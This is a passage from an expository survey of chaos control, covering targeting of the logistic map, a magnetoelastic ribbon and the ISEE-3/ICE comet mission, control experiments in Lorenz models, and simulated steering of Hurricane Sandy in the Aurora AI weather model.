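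All these theorems measure information about the system's present state and assume the controller already knows the system's rules. The controller of the logistic map, for instance, has to know that lowering r lowers the next x. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026), also from Dovetail, measures knowledge of the rules. It considers an environment with n states and m actions, where all possible rules are equally likely at first. Someone who sees a complete list of the best action in each state learns exactly n log₂ m bits about the rules. For ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. The result is the same for every goal except the trivial one of valuing all states equally.

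### Holding the logistic map without looking

A sighted controller that holds the logistic map at 0.75 passes the four tests of steering for the same reasons as the controller of the Hénon map. A blind controller limited to chaotic values of r can pass only the first test, having a target, because it can't make x any more likely to reach that target.

The result is different if the blind controller can make large changes. At r = 2.5 the map has a stable fixed point at 0.6, and x approaches it from every starting point between 0 and 1. Near 0.6, each step halves the error, so the map removes one bit of entropy per step without measurement. If a random disturbance of up to 0.01 follows each step, x stays within about 0.02 of the target.

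Someone who sets r to 2.5 to bring x to 0.6 passes all four tests. They chose the target beforehand, and x returns to it after a disturbance. Setting r to 2 would have brought x to 0.5 instead. If they had left r at 4, x would have been within 0.005 of 0.6 less than 1 percent of the time. Steering therefore doesn't always require information about the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd likewise point out that an action that takes many states to one lowers entropy even when the controller chooses it without information about the state.

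A blind controller has a narrower choice of targets. The fixed point is at (r − 1)/r and is stable only for r between 1 and 3, so the controller can hold x at any value up to 2/3. The fixed point reaches 0.75 only when r is 4, where it is unstable, so a controller has to measure x to hold it there.

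## Directing a metal ribbon and a spacecraft to a chosen state

Targeting uses small, calculated nudges to bring a chaotic system quickly from wherever it is to a chosen state. This shortens the wait before a controller can hold the system on an orbit. Troy Shinbrot, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke introduced the method in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990). They made one small change to an adjustable parameter, derived a formula for the time the system then needs to arrive, and confirmed the formula in simulations. The method still worked with a little noise or small errors in the model.

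### Following the reachable states forward

*Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport* (Bollt, 1995) explains the method with an example from Shinbrot and colleagues. The example uses the logistic map, with the parameter r normally at 3.9. The system starts at x = 0.4 and the target is 0.8. For the first step only, the controller may set r anywhere between 3.8 and 4.0. Each choice of r leads to a slightly different x, and these differences grow.

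| Steps taken | States the controller can reach | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 to 0.960 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.150 to 0.313 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.497 to 0.839 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 0.528 to 0.975 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 0.095 to 0.972 | 0.877 |

The states reachable after three steps include 0.8, and a numerical search shows that r ≈ 3.832 leads there. With that value x goes to 0.920, then 0.288, then 0.800, whereas without the nudge it would have reached 0.698. In five steps, the controller could have sent x to almost any state in the range in which x moves when r is 3.9.

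From the fourth step on, the set of reachable states also folds over itself, so two different nudges can lead to the same state. After many folds, the distance between the result and the target rises and falls irregularly as the nudge changes. *Scale-invariance of ruggedness measures in fractal fitness landscapes* (2016) treats this distance as a rugged landscape that a search has to cross, and suggests letting the arrival time vary, since the system may pass closer to the target a step earlier or later.

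### Nudging and waiting

Suppose the controller may change r by only 0.0001 instead of 0.1. The first interval is then a thousand times narrower. Differences grow by about 0.7 bits per step at r = 3.9, and a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the reachable states need roughly 14 more steps to spread as widely. In general the time is about

T = (1/λ) log₂(L/δ),

where δ is the width of the first interval and L is the width of the attractor. This is the formula for the prediction horizon, with the range of the nudge in place of the measurement error. A controller whose measurement error is as large as its nudges therefore gains nothing, because by the time it could reach any state, it no longer knows where the system is. The measurement has to be finer than the nudge.

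Waiting for a chance visit takes far longer. Macau and Grebogi (2008), in the *Handbook of Chaos Control*, give the average wait as proportional to

(1/ε)^D,

where ε is the size of the target region and D is the attractor's dimension near it, which need not be a whole number. If D is 1, a target a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times longer to reach by chance. In the logistic example, a controller could reach the smaller target in the same three steps, but it would have to set r more exactly. In systems with more variables, the time with targeting typically grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

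In *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), Shinbrot and colleagues steered three-variable systems close to states where they would stay forever if placed there exactly. Targeting brought one system that close in about 10 time units, when it would typically have taken 10¹⁰ without targeting.

Targeting replaces part of the waiting with preparation. Holding an orbit only requires knowing how the system behaves near it, but Bollt notes that targeting requires a long study of the whole attractor beforehand. The computer also has to try many nudges, because neighbouring trial paths separate exponentially and leave gaps in which it could miss the target. Bollt estimated that this approach would need about ten billion trial nudges for a 131-step path in one frictionless model.

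### Following the target backward

In a system with two variables, the states that one nudge can reach form a curve, which may wind around for a long time without touching a small target. Shinbrot and colleagues therefore also ran the system's rule backward from the target. Differences that shrink when the rule runs forward grow when it runs backward, so a small disc around the target becomes a long, thin strip. Every state in the strip reaches the target after a known number of steps, and the strip and the curve soon cross.

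Macau and Grebogi turn this into a procedure. The computer moves the reachable curve one step forward and the target region one step backward, checks whether they meet, and repeats until they do. It then cuts the original segment of reachable states in half, keeps the half that leads to the meeting point, and continues halving until it has located the starting point precisely enough. The controller changes the parameter to put the system at that point, then returns the parameter to normal. If the two sets meet after ten steps each, the system reaches the target in twenty steps.

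### The ribbon experiment

In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) applied targeting to a magnetoelastic ribbon, the kind of metal strip that Ditto, Rauseo and Spano had held on repeating orbits in 1990. They call their result "the first experimental verification" that the sensitivity of a chaotic system can be used to move it rapidly from any starting state to any accessible one.

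The controller acted by slightly changing the ribbon's stiffness. The researchers built a model of the motion from a series of measurements. The model needed only one variable, so the problem was much like the logistic example. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) had worked out a particularly simple procedure for such systems. According to Bollt, the ribbon typically took 500 steps to reach the target by itself and an average of 20 with targeting. If visits to the target occur at random once in 500 steps, a ribbon without a controller would arrive within 20 steps only about 4 percent of the time.

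Because neither the ribbon nor the model was perfect, the controller calculated a new nudge at every step. In the logistic example, if a disturbance adds 0.002 to x after the first step and nobody corrects it, x ends at 0.789 instead of 0.8. A controller that measures x again before the last step finds 0.2816 instead of the predicted 0.2882, sets r to 3.954 for that step, and still brings x to 0.8.

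The average of 20 steps therefore depended on repeated correction, and it doesn't show how far a single nudge would have steered the ribbon. If errors doubled at each step, noise of one part in a thousand would have spoiled the aim of a single nudge after about ten steps, halfway along an average path.

### Two expanding directions

Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a simulated mechanical system with four variables, in which small differences grow in two independent directions. The number of trial points needed to fill a region rises steeply with each added dimension, so they built a network of known paths instead of looking for the best one.

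Bollt compares the network to a tree. The trunk is a recorded path of 20 steps that ends at the target. The first branches are other 20-step paths that end near the trunk, and further branches lead to those. Once the tree is large enough, the system soon comes close to some part of it. The controller then nudges the system onto that branch and corrects the small mismatch wherever one recorded path joins another.

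In a typical case, the system reached a target region 10⁻⁴ across in an average of 35 steps, compared with roughly 10¹¹ without targeting. The second figure fits the formula for chance visits, because the attractor's dimension is about 2.8 and (10⁴)^2.8 is about 1.6 × 10¹¹. The controller changed only one parameter, but it did so many times. Repeated changes to a single parameter can correct two unstable directions, one after the other, provided the parameter affects both.

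### Sending ISEE-3 to a comet

Bollt also lists a space mission among the practical uses of chaos control, although its planners worked several years before the first papers on targeting. NASA launched ISEE-3 in August 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. The spacecraft followed an unstable path, called a halo orbit, around a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth toward the Sun. eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE* records 15 corrections over four years, each changing the spacecraft's velocity by an average of 2 metres per second.

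Engineers measure fuel by the total change in velocity it can produce. ISEE-3 started with enough for about 430 metres per second and still had about 310 in June 1982. Bollt calls this budget extremely limited. Brandt, in *The International Cometary Explorer (ICE) Mission to Comets Giacobini-Zinner and Halley*, instead describes a substantial surplus, left over because the planners had allowed for large launch errors that did not occur. Fanelli and Morris (1985), in *ICE Encounter Operations*, report that the surplus was not enough to reach comet Giacobini–Zinner without help.

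Robert Farquhar, the flight director, proposed to get that help from the Moon. According to *The Third International Sun-Earth Explorer, the First Halo Orbiter* (Dunham, Folta and colleagues, 2021), he realized that very small changes in velocity on the halo orbit could send the spacecraft to entirely different destinations. The spacecraft began to leave the halo orbit on 10 June 1982, and NASA agreed in August to aim for the comet, according to the dates in the agency's *ISEE-3/ICE*. ISEE-3 flew past the Moon five times in 1983, in March, April, September and October, and finally on 22 December, only 120 km above the surface. The last flyby raised its speed from about 4,800 to 8,000 km per hour. That gain of roughly 890 metres per second was nearly three times what all the fuel left in June 1982 could have provided. NASA then renamed the spacecraft the International Cometary Explorer (ICE).

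ISEE-3 made fifteen burns between the halo orbit and its escape from the Earth and Moon, according to eoPortal, and only four were planned. The other eleven were presumably corrections. A flyby magnifies errors because a spacecraft that passes slightly closer to the Moon leaves in a different direction, so controllers had to know the path accurately before each flyby. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) gives accuracies of 0.1 to 10 km in position and 0.3 to 2 cm per second in velocity.

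Errors grew more slowly on the way to the comet. If we ignore the Sun's gravity, an unnoticed error of 1 cm per second after the last flyby would have grown to about 540 km by the encounter 629 days later. The comet's position was a larger source of uncertainty. *Comet Exploration and Beyond*, published a few months after the flyby, said the comet's orbit varied by up to half a million kilometres from one passage to the next. Its tail was expected to be only about 5,000 km wide where the spacecraft would cross it. Astronomers found the comet again on 3 April 1984, very close to its predicted position. After more than two months of further observations, controllers made a major burn on 5 June 1985 and smaller ones on 9 July and 6 September.

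The scientists had to choose where to cross the tail. Close to the nucleus, dust might damage the spacecraft and the tail might not have fully formed. Farther away the tail is wider but swings more as the solar wind changes. Brandt describes a calculation that balanced these effects and led to an aim point 10,000 km behind the nucleus, with a 99 percent chance of hitting the tail. The September burn moved the aim point to 7,815 km. NASA reports that ICE passed 7,862 km from the nucleus on 11 September 1985, a difference of 47 km. (The abstract of *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) puts the redirection in 1987, two years after the encounter.)

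No single burn could have achieved this. The Moon supplied most of the extra speed, and small burns determined how its gravity would change the spacecraft's path. When they began, the controllers didn't know the spacecraft's later errors or the comet's exact orbit, so they had to postpone some decisions until they had measured both.

### Aiming 28 years ahead

The spacecraft's return shows how much an early burn can achieve when errors grow slowly. In 1986, controllers aimed it to pass the Moon again on 10 August 2014, hoping to bring it back into Earth orbit. Its thrusters did not fire between 1987 and 2014, yet it arrived on the intended day.

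Capture still required a late correction. On 8 July 2014 a private team, with NASA's permission, tried to change the spacecraft's velocity by 7 metres per second. The thrusters changed it by about 0.15 metres per second before they failed, apparently because the nitrogen that pushed fuel into them had run out. ICE passed 15,600 km from the Moon's surface and continued around the Sun.

### Slow paths to the Moon

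The Japanese spacecraft Hiten used chaotic motion to reach the Moon by ballistic capture, in which gravity draws a spacecraft into lunar orbit without a large braking burn. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* notes that this transfer and ISEE-3's route both took a long time. Motion under gravity has no friction and therefore no attractor. Its chaotic region consists of layers separated by partial barriers, and a spacecraft can wander in one layer for a long time before crossing into the next.

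Bollt looked for shorter routes by starting with a long, wandering path that eventually reaches the target. If the path returns close to a state it has already visited, the section between the two visits is a loop that made no progress. A small nudge at the first visit can put the spacecraft on the part of the path that follows the second. By cutting out these loops in a simplified model of the Earth and Moon, Bollt found a transfer that needed 38 percent less change in velocity than a comparable Hohmann transfer, the standard route with one burn at each end.

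### Any accessible target

The controllers of the ribbon and of ISEE-3 pass the first of the four tests, because people chose the target state and the comet before the system was on its way there. They also pass the second test, on disturbances, as long as they can keep making corrections. A single nudge from a known state only partly passes, like the aimed nudge in the doubling rule. ICE failed to enter Earth orbit in 2014 after its thrusters stopped working. On the fourth test, the ribbon had about a 4 percent chance of reaching the target state in 20 steps by itself, and a spacecraft that had drifted off its halo orbit would have had almost no chance of meeting a particular comet's tail.

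Targeting is strongest on the third test, because the same small nudges can lead to many different targets. But the claim made for the ribbon experiment covered only accessible states. For example, nudging r between 3.895 and 3.905 can never take the logistic map from 0.4 to 0.05. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) notes that researchers had proposed many targeting methods but seldom asked whether small nudges can reach every state of a chaotic set. It uses geometric control theory to argue that they can, but the argument doesn't cover states outside the set.

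Fuel and the positions of the Moon and comets limited where ISEE-3 could go. *Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory* (Muhonen, Davis and Dunham, 1984) describes several other workable series of lunar flybys, so the planners had a choice of routes. They had less choice of comets, because the spacecraft could not intercept Halley's comet, which was also approaching. The spacecraft passed about 40 million km from Halley in March 1986.

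## Keeping a model atmosphere out of an unwanted regime

The controllers in the ribbon experiment and the comet mission aimed for particular states. Preventing a flood is a less exacting goal, because almost any other weather will do. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether small pushes can achieve this kind of goal in Lorenz's three-variable model. They tried to keep the model on one wing of its attractor, so that the simulated fluid never reversed its direction of circulation.

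Japan has made weather control a national research goal. Its Moonshot programme is looking for ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). Its researchers are studying cloud seeding and heating the air. People can disturb the atmosphere only slightly, so the researchers also need simulations that show where and when a slight disturbance would help.

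### Forecasts that trigger a push

In a control simulation experiment, one run of the model stands in for nature, and the controller has no access to its true state. Earlier simulations of weather control usually lacked this restriction. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) criticizes them for treating one uncontrolled run as the truth and simply comparing it with a controlled run.

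Miyoshi and Sun's model advances in steps of 0.01 time units and takes about 75 steps to complete a loop around one wing. Every eight steps the controller receives readings of x, y and z, each with a typical error of 1.4. It estimates the state to within about 0.32 by combining these readings with its latest forecasts, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

The controller keeps three slightly different estimates and runs a forecast from each. If all three forecasts stay on the wing, it does nothing. If any of them switches, it compares that forecast with one that stays, using an earlier forecast if all three switch. It then pushes nature in the direction from the forecast that switches to the one that stays, with one push of the same size at each of the seven steps before the next reading.

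Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 experiments from different starting points for every combination of forecast length and push size. Each experiment lasted 1,000 rounds of observation, or about 107 loops, and counted as a success only if nature stayed on one wing throughout. Without control, the model takes about 2.3 loops on average to switch wings. Forecasts shorter than 2.5 loops rarely led to success, and longer ones generally did better. With forecasts of four loops, the results were as follows.

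| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.04 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* reported that the controller kept the model on one wing at least 80 percent of the time. However, Miyoshi and Sun counted whole runs, and a run failed if the model switched wings even once in 107 loops.

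To find out why the size of the pushes matters, they repeated the experiment and left out certain pushes. Choosing which to leave out required knowing nature's future, so no real controller could do it. With small pushes, leaving out those that failed to prevent a switch made the control much worse, because such pushes still add up over several rounds. Leaving out false alarms, where nature would have stayed on the wing anyway, made little difference. With pushes larger than 0.2, leaving out both kinds improved the control. A push of 0.5 is larger than the distance the controlled model moves by itself in one step, so an unnecessary push that large can do harm.

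### What sensitivity and observation each contribute

A push of 0.04 is an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate. Targeting needed a measurement finer than the nudge because it aimed a single nudge at a small region, whereas this controller pushes repeatedly and only has to keep the model on the right wing.

Small differences in this model double about once per loop on average, so they grow roughly 16-fold in four loops. An error of 0.32 in the estimate therefore becomes an error of about 5 in a forecast four loops ahead. Since x ranges from about −20 to 20, such a forecast is often still accurate enough to tell which way to push. A single push of 0.04 grows to only about 0.6 over four loops, but the controller can make 66 pushes per loop.

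The pushes can be small because the model is sensitive, and the controller uses observations to choose their direction. Miyoshi and Sun found that pushes in random directions were ineffective, although the model amplifies those too. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) repeated this test in a larger model in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*. Over 100 simulated years, random pushes left the distribution of values unchanged and did not reduce the number of extremes, just as the butterfly's wingbeat didn't change the chance of a tornado.

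### Preventing extremes with pushes in a few places

The Lorenz-96 model has 40 variables, which represent some unspecified weather quantity at 40 sites around a circle of latitude:

dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂)Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + F.

The product carries disturbances around the circle, −Xₖ damps them, and the constant F, set to 8, supplies energy. By convention, one time unit represents five days, so errors double about every 2.1 days.

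Sun and colleagues called a value extreme if it exceeded 14.217, which happened in about 200 six-hour periods per century. The controller received noisy readings every six hours and ran ten forecasts. When one of them contained an extreme, the controller pushed nature toward the forecast with the lowest value at that place and time. With forecasts of at least four days and pushes larger than half the estimation error, the controller prevented nearly all the extremes. Even the shortest forecasts and smallest pushes prevented more than 40 percent.

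These pushes acted on all 40 sites, which would be hard to arrange in a real atmosphere. The controller still prevented more than 60 percent of the extremes when it could push only the site where it expected the extreme. It prevented about 20 percent when it could push only one site chosen at random and fixed for the whole century. Pushing the 11 sites nearest the expected extreme worked about as well as pushing all 40, and took about six-sevenths of the effort.

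*Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options* (Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues, 2025) improved on the single-site result by simulating the options first. Once a day during an alert, the controller runs 400 forecasts, testing a push at each of the 40 sites from ten starting estimates. It chooses the site whose worst forecast is mildest. This prevented 94 percent of extremes, leaving about 12 per century instead of 200. Pushing at two sites prevented 99.4 percent, leaving about one per century.

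Much of the gain came from extra force. The single-site pushes lowered F at the chosen site from 8 to 6.4, which isn't a tiny change. They also took up to three times the effort of Sun and colleagues' method, and with equal effort the new method prevented only about 45 percent of events. Results for individual events could also be erratic. In one case, raising the push from 1.21 to 1.22 led the controller to choose different sites, and the peak changed drastically.

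### Planning several pushes ahead

Miyoshi and Sun's controller does not check whether other pushes would work better. For the same one-wing task, the controller in *Leading the Lorenz 63 system toward the prescribed regime* (Kawasaki and Kotsuki, 2024) plans eight steps of pushes at a time. It chooses the pushes that minimize their squared size plus a heavy penalty for every forecast step on the wrong wing. After the next reading, it makes a new plan if the forecast still shows a switch to that wing.

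With 50 forecasts of only 20 steps each, about a quarter of a loop, Kawasaki and Kotsuki's controller succeeded in 99.0 percent of 1,000 runs. Miyoshi and Sun's earlier method needed forecasts of about 300 steps, but it may have been about as reliable, because its runs were four times as long. If failures are equally likely at any time, 99 percent success over 2,000 steps corresponds to about 96 percent over 8,000, which is close to Miyoshi and Sun's best results.

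Acting later required stronger pushes, up to about 0.4 per step in a sample run. When Kawasaki and Kotsuki penalized pushes above 0.2, the success rate fell to 93.2 percent. They also found that planning from the estimate that led to the worst forecast was safer than planning from the average estimate.

When the controller could push only one variable, it succeeded in 95.6 percent of runs with y, 78.9 percent with x, and 2.0 percent with z. Miyoshi and Sun had succeeded by pushing z alone, probably because their forecasts were longer. In Lorenz's equations, z affects x only through y, and it affects y only through the product xz. Just before a switch, x is close to zero, so a push to z has almost no effect on either. A controller with four loops' warning can push z while x is still large.

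Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy*, also found that planning did better than Miyoshi and Sun's method when forecasts were short and pushes were weak. But the amount of computing that planning requires would be a serious obstacle in a full weather model. Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, reduces the computing by using the technique forecasters use to correct a forecast with new readings. The controller enters a safe value, 12, as if an instrument had already reported it for the following day, and the technique calculates the pushes that would bring the Lorenz-96 model into line with that value.

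### Waiting for a sensitive moment

Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, a study first released in 2025, used sensitivity to decide when to push. One of their two test systems was the Lorenz-84 model, a simplified picture of the winds at middle latitudes:

dX/dt = −Y² − Z² − aX + aF

dY/dt = XY − bXZ − Y + G

dZ/dt = bXY + XZ − Z

X is the strength of the jet stream, and Y and Z describe large eddies that grow by taking energy from it. F and G represent the temperature contrasts between equator and pole and between land and ocean. Liu and colleagues treated strong eddies as a stand-in for atmospheric rivers, narrow bands of moist air that can cause heavy rain. They tried to keep |Y| + |Z| below 2.4, a level the uncontrolled model exceeded about a tenth of the time.

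At each step, the controller calculates the current growth rate of the fastest-growing small difference. It acts only if this rate is above a threshold, because a small push will then have a large effect. It then looks for the weakest pushes that would keep the model within bounds for the next ten steps. In the sample run, the eddies stayed within bounds, and the control energy was below 2 percent of the system's energy most of the time.

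Energy here means the squared length of the push divided by the squared length of the state. A push with 2 percent of the energy has about 14 percent of the state's length, so it is larger than it sounds. In the one-wing task, the energy was nearly always below 0.03 percent, or less than 2 percent of the length, and the controller acted at 201 of 2,000 steps. A comparison controller that responded only to the model's position used more energy and did worse, which suggests that timing the pushes by sensitivity saves effort.

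Too much sensitivity can also make the controller fail. When Liu and colleagues started the one-wing task near the boundary between the wings, the controller at first couldn't prevent switches without exceeding its limit on push size. It succeeded only after the model had settled near one wing.

The same researchers varied F with the seasons in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025). They used a statistical model to sort the simulated weather into nine states, one of which accounted for more than 90 percent of the strongest eddies. They pushed only when the risk of entering a dangerous state was high, which reduced the peaks substantially while requiring action at 2.5 percent of steps.

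### Rarer observations and wrong models

When Miyoshi and Sun took readings every 25 steps instead of every eight, the estimation error rose from 0.32 to 0.76, but the success rates stayed broadly similar. In the Lorenz-96 model, Sun and colleagues switched from readings every six hours to one a day. The error doubled and the controller prevented clearly fewer extremes, although it now gave 19 pushes per alarm instead of four. Even these longer intervals were short, at one third and one half, respectively, of the time errors take to double. If errors doubled several times between readings, each reading would have to supply several times as much information.

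Observing fewer variables did less damage, and in one case it apparently helped. When Miyoshi and Sun's controller observed only x, its estimates were almost three times worse, yet it succeeded in all 40 runs with pushes from 0.03 to 0.1. It had failed in one to seven of them when it observed all three variables. Perhaps poorer estimates make the three forecasts differ more, so one predicts a switch sooner and the controller starts earlier. Observing only z doesn't work, because z takes the same values on both wings.

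With half the Lorenz-96 sites unobserved, Sun and colleagues' controller prevented almost as many extremes but needed more effort. Mitsui and colleagues' single-site method lost up to 26 percent of its success rate. With two sites, the loss was 5 to 10 percent, and adjusting the estimation procedure reduced it to at most 4 percent.

A wrong model could be a more serious problem. In the experiments of Miyoshi and Sun and of Sun and colleagues, the forecasts use exactly the same equations as nature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't work if the model can't predict extremes, because no forecast would then trigger a push. Liu and colleagues added random noise to represent errors in the model and the observations. But this noise changes direction from step to step and partly cancels out, whereas a wrong value for F would bias every forecast in the same way. Mitsui and colleagues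 list model uncertainty among the conditions they have yet to test.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a physical way to deliver the pushes. The controller adds a number to a variable or changes a term in its equation. The meteorologist Eugenia Kalnay suggested in Physics World that operators might briefly change the drag of wind turbines, but stressed that this was hypothetical. Nagai and colleagues point out that the atmosphere's energy is orders of magnitude greater than anything people can apply.

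The models also lack the small eddies that may limit real forecasts to about two weeks, so they may make early action look easier than it is.

The model also leaves out almost all side effects. Miyoshi and Sun warn that staying in one wing of the attractor may not be desirable in every respect. In a real atmosphere, rain that misses a city falls somewhere else, and Kawasaki and Kotsuki mention possible harm to biodiversity and electricity production.

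### A regime as the target

The first test of steering requires a small target fixed in advance. Staying on one wing for 107 loops is a very improbable target. Although the uncontrolled model spends half its time on that wing, it would normally switch wings dozens of times over that many loops. Avoiding extremes in the Lorenz-96 model for a century is similarly improbable. More than 99.8 percent of six-hour periods have no extremes, but an uncontrolled century would almost never be free of them. The controllers also pass the fourth test, because these outcomes would have been extremely unlikely without them.

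The controllers pass the second test within the limits of the experiments. The one-wing controllers succeeded from most of the starting points tried, even with noisy readings, but had trouble when they started near the boundary. Nobody tested them with a systematically wrong model.

On the third test, the other wing would work equally well as a target. Lorenz's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so mirror-image pushes would keep the model there. A controller could probably also make extremes more frequent. Mitsui and colleagues took their idea from a technique that produces rare events in simulations by repeatedly selecting the slightly disturbed runs that are heading toward one.

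The controller controls much less of the model's behavior than the controller of an orbit does. It can keep the model on the chosen wing for 107 loops, but it doesn't determine where on the wing the model will be at any particular time.

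## Moving a hurricane in a simulated atmosphere

The first attempts to change a hurricane were on real storms. On 16 September 1961, an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the eyewall of Hurricane Esther, the ring of tall thunderclouds around the storm's centre. Silver iodide makes moisture in clouds freeze, which releases heat. A second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy near the eyewall. The United States followed with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981 without confirming a robust effect, according to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) says that the project ran few actual experiments and that its results were inconclusive.

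In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using the atmosphere's sensitivity to small changes by computing the smallest one that would divert a storm. The experiments with Lorenz's simplified atmospheres use the same idea, but those models contain no hurricanes.

### Three disasters in an AI weather model

Huang and colleagues want to push the winds that carry a hurricane along rather than the hurricane itself. They tested this in Aurora, an AI weather model trained on records of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours. It produces longer forecasts by repeating that step. In each simulation, the researchers changed temperature and humidity once, at two or three places, several days before the event reached its peak, and then let the forecast run.

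Changing the simulated atmosphere seven days before Hurricane Sandy's landfall in 2012 moved the storm about 322 km from its position in the unchanged forecast. In a simulation of the 2021 Texas freeze, the extreme cold was about 10 °C milder. A simulated atmospheric river from 2022 carried about 5 percent less moisture, under conditions that favoured the attempt.

These changes warmed the air locally by 6.7 to 10.4 °C, though Huang and colleagues call them small. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026), a fuller account of the Sandy experiment, reports warming of 12.7 °C at an altitude of about 3 km and 21 °C below 1 km for the same displacement. Relative humidity fell from about 86 to 17 percent. The change applied to moist air within three circles, each 600 km across. Two of the circles overlap, and the three together cover about 750,000 km²,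 an area larger than Texas.

The researchers imitated cloud seeding that freezes 60 percent of the water vapour, which they estimate is about a thousand times beyond present capability. With a nearly realistic 10 percent, Sandy moved only 9.1 km, about a third of the width of one of Aurora's grid cells. If the effect were proportional to the size of the intervention, Sandy would have moved about 54 km.

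Most of the displacement came late. Five days after the change, the two simulated storms were only 36 km apart. Sandy was then turning north into a region where a trough of low pressure could either pull it west toward New Jersey or leave it at sea. The original storm went west and the altered one went southeast, so the gap grew ninefold in two days.

The researchers had chosen the three sites by computing how quickly neighbouring parcels of air would drift apart over 48 hours. Near Sandy the parcels were all converging, so the chosen sites were those where they converged least. The push shifted the storm a small distance before it reached a sensitive place, rather than exploiting rapid growth at the sites themselves.

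### A distance without a destination

The Sandy experiment had no target track. The researchers measured success as the distance between the altered storm and the original one, in any direction. They also tried other places and times, with the following results.

| Where the researchers made the change | Displacement at the end of the forecast (km) |
|---|---|
| Three selected sites around the Caribbean, at the start | 322.9 |
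| Five random sets of sites in the same region, at the start | 29.8 to 135.1 |
| Jet stream over the North Atlantic, at the start | 26.8 |
| North Pacific, three days before the end | 0.0 |
| North Pacific, two days before the end | 121.5 |
| North Pacific, one day before the end | 616.6 |

The largest displacement sent Sandy west, toward the continent's interior. By the experiment's measure, this was almost twice as successful as sending the storm out to sea. The experiment therefore fails the first test of steering, because nobody chose a target in advance. Someone who wanted Sandy to stay at sea could pick the Caribbean run from the table, but only after seeing where every storm went.

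The comparison with random sites shows that location matters. The selected sites moved the storm 3.3 times as far as the random ones did on average, although this compares one selected set with five random ones, for a single storm. One random set included a site almost identical to the most effective selected site. This set moved the storm farthest of the five, which the researchers take as support for their method. But that site moved the storm 206 km when they changed it alone, and the random set with two further sites moved it only 135 km. The effects of several changes evidently don't just add up, so each combination would need its own forecast.

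A planner could run thousands of such forecasts and choose a push that sends the storm where people want it. That would be targeting, the method used on the metal ribbon, and the plan would then have to pass the second test by working from many starting states. Nobody has tried this for Sandy. Every run began from the same state of the atmosphere, and Aurora was both the planner's forecast and the world in which the plan succeeded.

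Errors in real forecasts suggest how hard the second test would be. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve Pacific typhoons and found that the main European forecast model misplaced them by an average of 382 km after five days. The push had moved Sandy 36 km in the same time. A shift that small matters only if the storm is about to pass close to the dividing line between two routes. A planner whose forecast may be wrong by ten times that distance can't know whether it will, so the push might save a city, do nothing, or bring ashore a storm that would have stayed at sea.

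The result wasn't checked with a second, independent model. Aurora was trained partly on a reconstruction of past weather that includes 2012, so its training data may have included the real Sandy. Huang (2026) puts the limit of Aurora's useful guidance on extreme events at about 7 to 10 days, so a seven-day experiment is close to that limit. One result in the table also looks physically doubtful. After the last change in the North Pacific, Sandy shifted by 223 km almost at once, although the altered air was 5,400 to 8,400 km away. Winds can't carry a disturbance that far in a few hours, but a neural network can connect distant places in a single step, and Aurora isn't required to obey physical conservation laws.

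An earlier survey, described in *Steering Tropical Cyclones*, warmed the air over the Pacific by a smaller amount, 2.5 °C, at 50 places in turn. Sandy's track typically moved by less than 30 km, and by about 160 km at most. The 322 km shift came from sites around the Caribbean, although *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* introduces the Sandy experiment as a test of pushing the jet stream upstream of a hurricane. The push in the Atlantic jet stream moved the track less than a tenth as far.

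### Small errors that grow too slowly

An AI weather model can forecast well and still respond wrongly to a small disturbance. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested Aurora and five other AI models. They took five estimates of the atmosphere's state on one day in June 2021, shrank the differences between them to a thousandth of their normal size, and ran a forecast from each. They did the same with a physics-based model whose grid cells were only 2.5 km wide.

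In the physics-based model, the variance of the winds across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, so typical differences in wind grew about 300-fold. This happened mainly where it was raining. Growth then slowed, and after two days the variance was doubling about once a day. In Aurora, the variance grew at the slow rate from the start. Some other AI models showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two of them, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different kind of processor.

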